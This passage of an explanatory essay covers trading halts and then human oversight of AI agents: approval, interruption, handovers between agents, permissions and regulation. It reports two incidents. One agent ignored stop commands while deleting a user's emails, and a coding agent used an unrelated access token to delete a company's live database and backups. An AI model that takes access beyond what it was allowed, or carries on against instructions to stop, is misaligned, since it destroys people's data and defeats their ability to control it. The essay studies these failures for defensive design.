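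These pauses are routine. There were 10,763 in 2025, or about 43 per trading day. Only about one in nine episodes at the edge of a band led to a pause.

An earlier type of halt stopped trading in some of the stocks affected by Knight's orders, but it could not have stopped the whole episode because many of the 154 stocks moved too little to trigger it. Today's system would have a similar weakness, because its reference price follows a steady rise. A stock that rose steadily by 10% over 45 minutes would stay within about 2% of its reference price. Only Knight's own limits could have caught a fault that spread its orders across so many stocks.

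A separate system halts the whole market. According to the NYSE's *Market-Wide Circuit Breakers FAQ* (2024), a fall of 7% or 13% in the S&P 500 share index stops trading for at least 15 minutes, unless it happens late in the day. A fall of 20% ends trading for the day. During a halt, traders have time to reconsider orders they placed in different conditions, and they can still cancel those waiting on the exchange.

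People can take part in the reopening because the halt has given them time. The exchange collects orders, then holds an auction at a single price. On the NYSE, a trader called a designated market maker usually runs the auction electronically, but can run it manually when conditions are difficult. A manual auction may start late, which does little harm because trading is already halted. On NYSE Arca, a sister exchange, software runs the auctions. If it cannot find a price within the permitted range, it widens the range and tries again five minutes later.

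It is unclear how much the manual option improves the result. NYSE reported in *DMMs Return to the Floor (and to Auctions)* (2021) that after market makers returned to the trading floor in January 2021, reopening prices were closer to prices over the next two minutes. But trading volume and volatility changed at the same time, and the exchange has an interest in promoting its floor. The market also kept operating when the pandemic closed the floor in March 2020. Market makers took part electronically, and the exchange ran any auctions they could not, according to the Federal Register (2020).

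In 2025 the NYSE created a type of halt for failures or delays in the shared feed of market prices, as summarised in PolicyRisk's *NYSE Tweaks Trading Halt Rules for Smoother Market Data*. The exchange can also review trades made after it declares a halt but before everyone receives the notice. In February 2026 it changed the reference prices for its opening and reopening auctions, according to PolicyRisk's *NYSE Sharpens Auction Price Calculations for Fairness* (2026).

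### Trading through the night

Five American exchanges planned a larger change for the evening of 6 December 2026, when they would begin trading 23 hours a day, five days a week. Mint's *Nasdaq, NYSE Arca, and more* lists Nasdaq and NYSE Arca among them, while the main NYSE keeps its existing hours. ABC News' *US stock markets to launch overnight trading late Sunday* (2026) reports that overnight trading through brokers and private venues made up only 0.8% of US volume in the second quarter, and that analysts expect larger price swings overnight than in the daytime.

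The rules for halting trades will be different at night. The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026) approves temporary price bands between 9 p.m. and 4 a.m., generally set 20% below the lower of two earlier prices and 20% above the higher. If a stock closed at $100 and last traded at $110 in the early evening, it could trade overnight between $80 and $132. The exchange that lists the stock can decide to halt it, but reaching the edge of the band does not trigger an automatic pause. A halted stock stays closed until the overnight session ends.

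The SEC chose the long halt because the next session will probably have more buyers and sellers, which should produce a more reliable price. This is sensible for a stock that few people are trading at 2 a.m. But the wide bands and the lack of automatic pauses let a runaway program move prices further before trading stops than it could during the day, and fewer staff may be at work to notice it. A broker that trades overnight therefore has a greater need for limits that automatically cut off its own software.

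## AI agents: approval, interruption and handover between agents

Knight's program could only send orders, so a limit on orders would have contained it. An AI agent can take many more kinds of action, so its limits are harder to write. An agent is software built around an AI model, usually a language model, that pursues a goal over several steps by operating other programs. Software developers use agents to write and test code, and businesses use them to answer customers, update records and make payments.

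### How an agent acts

The model only produces text. To delete a file, it writes a request that names a tool and the file. A surrounding program checks the request against its permission rules, runs the tool and adds the result to the text that the model reads next. The cycle repeats until the model treats the task as finished or something stops it.

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), separates an agent's action-space, which is what its tools and permissions let it do, from its autonomy, which is how freely it can decide what to do within those limits. An agent that can delete a database is dangerous even under strict instructions, because it may misread them. Read-only access would prevent it from damaging records, however freely it planned its work.

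A person can step in at four points.

| When | What the person does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Before the plan | Accepts, changes or rejects the proposed steps | The agent may meet a problem that the plan did not cover |
| Before an action | Permits or refuses one request | The request may not show its consequences |
| During the run | Watches and interrupts | The harmful action may finish first |
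| Afterwards | Checks the records and reverses mistakes | Some actions are irreversible |

The first two are forms of approval, and the third is supervisory control. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) calls approval "human in the loop" and supervisory control "human on the loop". It uses "out of the loop" for agents that run without human review, but engineers use it for a supervisor who has lost track of what the system is doing or is out of practice.

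### Two deletions

In February 2026 Summer Yue, who directs AI alignment research at Meta, was using an open-source agent called OpenClaw to manage her email. It had worked well on a test inbox for weeks and she had come to trust it, according to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*. She gave it access to her own inbox and told it to confirm before acting.

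A language model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so an agent on a long job replaces the earlier part of its record with a summary. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) reports Yue's explanation that the summary left out her instruction. The agent then started deleting emails without asking and carried on even though she repeatedly told it to stop. International Business Times UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* quotes her as saying that she could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer that hosted it, where she killed all its processes.

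The accounts differ on the damage. OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), an AI-generated summary, reports the loss of hundreds of emails, while the AI Incident Database records only that the agent tried to delete them. It is unclear whether Yue permanently lost any.

Yue's safeguard was an instruction in the agent's text. Compression removed it, but the agent still had access to the mailbox and could delete email. Losing the instruction would have done little harm if the email tool had refused every deletion that Yue had not confirmed. Her stop commands had the same weakness, because they were also messages for the agent to read. Killing the processes worked because it did not depend on the agent's response.

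A second case shows how little time a user may have. On 24 April 2026 a coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, which supplies software to car rental firms. The agent was working in a staging environment, a separate copy for testing. SecureWorld's *When the Machine Guesses* describes how it ran into a problem, looked for a way round it and found an access token in an unrelated file. The token permitted any action at Railway, the company that hosted the database. The agent used the token to delete a storage volume that it took to be part of the staging environment, but the volume held the live data and the backups.

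An AI coding agent deleted PocketOS's production database and backups in nine seconds with a single command. Railway's system carried out the command without requiring confirmation, so even a supervisor who noticed at once would have had nothing to interrupt. The outage lasted 30 hours, according to OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). TechRepublic's *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* reports that PocketOS restored the database from a three-month-old backup, while PC Gamer credits Railway with a good outcome. The two reports may describe different stages of the same recovery.

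According to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, described the incident as a failure of the whole industry. He said the industry was connecting agents to live systems faster than it was making those connections safe. He blamed Railway more than Cursor. Others replied that he had chosen to give an agent critical work, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*. Both criticisms seem fair, but Railway could have fixed its part most easily, by asking for confirmation and storing the backups elsewhere.

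The agent later wrote that it had guessed and broken its own rules. That statement is weak evidence of why it acted, because the model wrote it after the event in reply to an angry user. The record of the command is more useful because it shows which token the agent used and what that token allowed.

### How carefully do people approve?

Anthropic has published unusually detailed figures on Claude Code, its coding agent. The figures below come from *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) and *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026).

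| What users did | Share |
|---|---|
| Approved a request for a single action | 97% |
| Rejected a proposed plan | 39% |
| Started a session with permission checks bypassed | 25% of sessions |
| Let the agent run with full automatic approval | About 20% of new users' sessions, over 40% after 750 sessions |
| Interrupted the agent | 5% of turns for new users, about 9% for experienced ones |

An approval rate of 97% does not prove that people are careless, because a perfect reviewer would approve 97 of every hundred requests if only three were bad. The rejected plans are more informative, since they show that the same users often object when a question gives them something to think about.

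Experienced users approve individual steps less often and interrupt more, which Anthropic interprets as a move from checking each step to active monitoring. That is plausible, but most interruptions are not emergency stops. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical information or a correction (32% of cases), and another 17% of interruptions came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. The count also omits cases where a user should have interrupted but did not.

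In a controlled study, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and gave them coding work with Claude Code. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused when the command appeared early in the session, compared with about 5% when it came after 50 or more other requests.

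Anthropic also tested auto mode, in which a second AI model reviews the agent's requests, on the same commands. It blocked 937 of them (89%), including 800 that the testers approved. The testers refused six commands that auto mode allowed, so adding their check to auto mode would have raised the total blocked to 943 (89.6%), an increase of about half a percentage point.

The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had nothing to lose from a mistake, and Anthropic had a product to promote. Developers protecting their own data would probably do better. But the decline over a session matches what Bainbridge reported about vigilance, and ownership alone seems unlikely to turn 5% into a dependable safeguard.

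Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode and may have kept manual approval for riskier work.

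### What approval costs

Suppose a developer's agent makes 200 requests a day and the developer spends 20 seconds on each:

*200 × 20 seconds = 4,000 seconds ≈ 67 minutes*

The developer would pass the fiftieth request a quarter of the way through the day. After the fiftieth request, the testers caught one dangerous command in 20.

Suppose one request in 1,000 is dangerous (an invented figure) and the developer catches 13.6% of those, as the testers did. In a year of 250 working days, the developer reviews 50,000 requests, of which 50 are dangerous. The reviews take 278 hours and stop about seven dangerous actions, or one for about every 40 hours of review. The other 43 go ahead with the developer's approval on record.

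If the agent asked only about its ten most consequential actions each day, the same 67 minutes would give the developer almost seven minutes for each, enough to open the file or check what a token permits. Ten requests a day are also easier to take seriously than 200.

Irreversible actions may be rare enough for a person to approve each one. In a sample of nearly a million tool requests from customers' agents, Anthropic found that only 0.8% appeared irreversible. At that rate, 200 requests would include one or two. However, Claude classified the requests without access to the full system around each one.

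### Recognising the consequential action

Whether an action can be undone is often unclear from its wording. Deleting a storage volume is recoverable if the backups are elsewhere but disastrous if they are on the same volume, as at PocketOS. Uploading a company's code to its private store is routine, but uploading it to a public one leaks it. Steps that are harmless individually can also cause harm together, as when an agent copies a customer list into a report and later emails the report.

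The reviewer also has to know what the user agreed to. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a user who asked an agent to "clean up old branches", meaning old versions of some code. The agent prepared to delete branches on the shared server, but the user might have meant only the copies on their own machine. Another user said "cancel my job", and the agent picked the job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to a colleague.

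Auto mode's reviewing model sees the user's messages and the agent's requests, but not the agent's explanations, which might persuade it that a bad action was fine. A quick first check errs towards blocking, and a slower second check re-examines whatever the first one flagged. An early version produced these results:

| | Harmless actions blocked | Unauthorised risky actions missed |
|---|---|---|
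| First check alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both checks | 0.4% | 17% |

Out of 200 harmless requests a day, the first check alone would wrongly block 17, while both checks together would block about one. But adding the second check lets through more than twice as many dangerous actions. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model identified the danger but wrongly classified the user as having consented. The 17% miss rate for the two checks together comes from only 52 real cases, so the true rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%.

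Results from other tests are very different. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises a test with deliberately varied prompts and an older model, in which auto mode missed 81% of the actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. The miss rate evidently depends on how ambiguous the requests are. Anthropic's later study used clearly dangerous commands, which are the easiest to catch.

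The early version of auto mode handed the decision to the user after it had blocked three actions in a row or 20 in a session. The user might then have to judge the hardest request of the session after an hour without reviewing anything.

Anthropic made auto mode the default for many Claude Code users in August 2026, but it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the software developer Willison (2026) accepts that auto mode works better than asking users for constant approval, but points out that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through. He prefers to keep agents away from data and tools that could do harm. His approach looks stronger for the worst cases, because it does not depend on a person or a machine recognising them.

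### What one agent passes to another

Many systems divide a task among several agents. The agents may work in sequence, each using the previous one's output, or under a supervising agent that assigns the work. In a third arrangement, which IMDA calls a swarm, they work at the same time and hand tasks to one another as needed. Dividing the task allows each agent to have only the tools its part requires, but every division adds a handover.

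| What should pass across | What can get lost | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | The user's exact words and limits | The second agent does more than the user asked |
| History | Failed attempts, and which statements were guesses | It treats a guess as a fact |
| Permissions | The purpose for which someone granted them | It uses broad access for a narrow job |
| Unfinished actions | Payments already sent or jobs still waiting | It pays twice, or nobody cancels the first payment |

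Suppose a user asks for a list of inactive customers and adds that nothing should be deleted. The supervising agent finds the list and tells a second agent to "clear out the inactive customers". In Claude Code, this instruction takes the place of the user's message, so everything in it looks fully authorised. Anthropic therefore has the reviewing model check a task when one agent delegates it, while the task can still be compared with the user's original words. A second check, when the results come back, can only add a warning.

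Small losses accumulate. If each handover preserves a restriction 95% of the time (again an invented figure), the chance that it survives ten is

*0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60*

Compression works like a handover from an agent to its later self, and Yue's instruction was lost in it. Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* reports that the NCSC advises repeating critical instructions during long tasks but warns against relying on prompts alone. A restriction in the permission system applies whether or not the agent remembers it.

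An agent's permissions can cause trouble when they still apply to requests from people who lack those permissions. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with five other cyber security agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain, gives the example of a purchasing agent with broad access to finance, email and contracts. Other agents come to trust whatever it produces. Someone without the authority to approve a payment can then get one approved by sending this agent a well-worded request, and the records show only normal activity by a trusted agent. Security engineers call this a confused deputy.

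Unfinished actions are the easiest thing to forget in a handover. In one case, an "engine kill" command meant for one Shadow drone reached another. An agent that takes over a payment task needs to know which payments the previous agent has sent, including any the bank has not yet confirmed.

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) provides the best-known measurements of such failures. It examined records of multi-agent systems at work and sorted the failures into 14 types. Roughly a third of the failures arose between agents, for example when one withheld information, ignored another's contribution or failed to ask what an unclear instruction meant. Most of the rest came from poor system design or weak checking of the results. Today's models are much more capable than the ones studied, so the proportions have probably changed, but even a more capable model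 can't follow a restriction that nobody passed to it.

### Permissions, owners, previews and stops

An agent should receive its own narrow permissions for each task instead of inheriting those of the user or agent that started it. If the agent's token at PocketOS had been limited to the staging environment, the agent could not have touched the live database, whatever it guessed. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends credentials that expire when the job ends, a record of who granted which permissions to whom, and a ban on agents changing their own privileges. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that the NCSC also advises giving each agent a distinct identity, so that investigators can tell its actions from a person's.

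Narrow permissions take work to set up, and agents stop to ask for access they lack, so users loosen the rules. By June 2026, 43% of active command-line users of Claude Code had written rules that let it run programs in general-purpose languages such as Python without asking, which in practice lets it do almost anything. Users are more likely to keep permissions that closely fit the task than ones that block ordinary work.

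Every action an agent takes also needs a person responsible for it. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use* reports that teams should decide before deployment who owns the system, approves its access, monitors it, reviews incidents and can stop it. When agents delegate to other agents, the responsible person's name should stay on record with the task, so that a deletion four steps later can still be traced to them. The Straits Times' *Why it’s hard for humans to have the final say over AI* says that Amazon reportedly requires senior engineers to sign off on AI-assisted changes by junior colleagues, and warns that a person in that position can become Elish's moral crumple zone. Requiring the sign-off is fair only if the engineer has time to read the changes and authority to reject them.

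A preview shows what an action will do before the system carries it out. For a deletion, the tool could list the exact records and the date of the last separate backup, and accept approval for that list only. If the agent later adds a record, it has to ask for approval again. The tool should produce the preview from the actual data, because an agent that has misunderstood the action will describe it wrongly. Where a preview is impractical, the tool can keep deleted data for a week so that people can restore it.

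Stopping an agent is harder when it has started others. Closing the first agent's window may leave the others running on another computer. The NCSC wants organisations to be able to "pull the plug" immediately, which may mean cutting the agents' network access and their connection to the model as well as ending a process. As at Knight, stopping the software does not cancel what it has already sent, such as the payment instruction in Gulf News's example. A stop should therefore reach every agent that the task created, block new ones, and leave a person with a list of pending actions and a separate login for cancelling them.

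The stop also has to be fast enough. According to Gulf News, OpenAI's rule for its most severe monitoring alerts is to pause the activity unless staff establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This sensibly makes stopping the default, and it can limit a long incident. But the PocketOS deletion took about nine seconds, and an incident that short could be over long before the pause.

A version of the request-and-accept protocol for the McCain would work for planned handovers between agents. The receiving agent would repeat back the goal, the restrictions and the unfinished actions, and the software would end the sending agent's permissions only after checking these against the original task.

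### What the guidance asks for

Governments mostly agree that people should supervise agents, but they differ on how much an organisation must do. The NCSC published interim advice on 20 August 2026, after several incidents of AI systems acting outside their instructions, and is preparing formal guidance to replace it. Singapore's framework dates from January 2026, and IMDA revised it in May. The European Union's AI Act is law, and its Article 14 requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants.

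| | NCSC | Singapore | EU AI Act, Article 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies to | Organisations running fairly autonomous agents | Organisations deploying agents | High-risk AI systems, whether or not they are agents |
| When a person approves | Depends on the possible consequences | At significant checkpoints, such as irreversible actions | No general duty to approve each action |
| Stopping | Immediate halt, including network and model connections where necessary | Ability to pause or take over when person and agent work together | A stop button or similar procedure that leaves the system in a safe state |
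| Keeping people attentive | Named responsibility and real-time monitoring | Regular audits of whether oversight works | Overseers must be able to stay aware of automation bias |

MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* describes automation bias as the tendency to trust a system too much because it has worked well before. Singapore's revised framework deals with this most concretely, by recommending tracking how often reviewers overrule an agent and how quickly they respond. An overruling rate of 3% could mean that the agent is good or that the reviewer is inattentive, but a reviewer who approves long commands in half a second is clearly not reading them. An organisation could learn more by occasionally inserting a harmless imitation of a dangerous request, as Anthropic's experimenters did.

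The Act's oversight duties were due to apply to most high-risk uses from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as recruitment and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as machinery. The duties would generally not cover an ordinary coding agent, even though it could delete a company's records.

The six agencies behind the Australian Signals Directorate's guidance take the strictest position, advising organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and to require human approval before any high-impact action. They say that designers or operators, not the agent system, should decide when approval is needed. Auto mode only partly follows this rule, because its designers write the categories of forbidden action but an AI model decides whether a particular action falls into one and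 whether the user has agreed to it.

IMDA accepts that people cannot practically oversee every agent continuously at scale, and the evidence on reviewers supports that view. The agencies can reply that poor reviewing is a reason to give agents less dangerous work. But their advice depends on being able to tell which work is low-risk. According to ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense*, Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, thinks that how to prove work is low-risk still needs research.

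### When the agent's tools move things

Some agents already send commands that may affect physical equipment. Anthropic's sample of tool requests included a group of requests to move containers of sodium metal and other reactive chemicals in laboratories, though some may have been simulations. Engineers use the term operational technology for computers that control physical equipment, such as pumps, power grids and production lines.

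Restoring a backup may undo an office agent's mistake, but reopening a valve does not bring back the water that drained out. Shutting down an agent that has set a heater to full power leaves the heater on, so a plant needs a safe fallback state that ordinary equipment can reach without the agent.

The main official advice is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, Australia's cyber security centre and several partners published in December 2025. It advises operators to understand the risks of AI, use it only where the benefits justify those risks, govern and test it, and keep human oversight and fail-safes. It also advises against letting language models make safety decisions for a plant, and warns that staff who rely on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails.

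A cautious design therefore lets the agent recommend a new target temperature, which an operator can accept, but leaves the valve to a conventional controller that rejects any target outside fixed limits. A separate safety system shuts off the heat if the temperature still rises too far. Like the simple controller in Simplex, the conventional controller and the safety system work even if the agent's reasoning is wrong, provided they have their own sensors.

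### Must someone still be able to do the work?

Studies have begun to measure skill loss among AI users. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres where doctors had started using AI to spot growths in the bowel. In examinations done without AI, the share of patients in whom doctors found at least one precancerous growth fell from 28.4% before AI was introduced to 22.4% afterwards. The doctors were experienced, so this was a decline in an established skill. But the study did not assign patients at random, and a change in the patients or the workload might explain part of the difference.

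People may also fail to learn a skill at all. For *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin asked 52 programmers to complete tasks with an unfamiliar software library. Those with an AI assistant were not significantly faster, and they averaged 50% on a quiz about the library afterwards, against 67% for those without. Participants who asked the assistant for explanations tended to learn more than those who let it write the code. The experiment covered one short session with a chat assistant, so it cannot show the effects of delegating work to agents for years, but its results match Bainbridge's worry about a next generation that has never operated the plant.

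A developer who uses agents needs to be able to read a command and see that it would delete live data. The testers apparently failed to use this skill, and Shen and Tamkin's participants were failing to learn it. Someone also has to know how to restore the database. These results don't mean that everyone who uses an agent must be able to replace it. A developer could not type as fast as a team of agents, just as no trader could have done SMARS's work.

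Being able to work without agents matters more where customers or equipment can't wait for the repair. IMDA's revised framework links the loss of "tradecraft" to business continuity for this reason. A firm could have staff complete some real tasks without agents every month, much as an airline might have its pilots fly by hand now and then, and could also have them practise recovering from a deletion. Practice may not be enough, because staff may also need separate records. During PocketOS's outage, a rental clerk could still have handed over a car, but would have needed a list of bookings that did not depend on the missing database.
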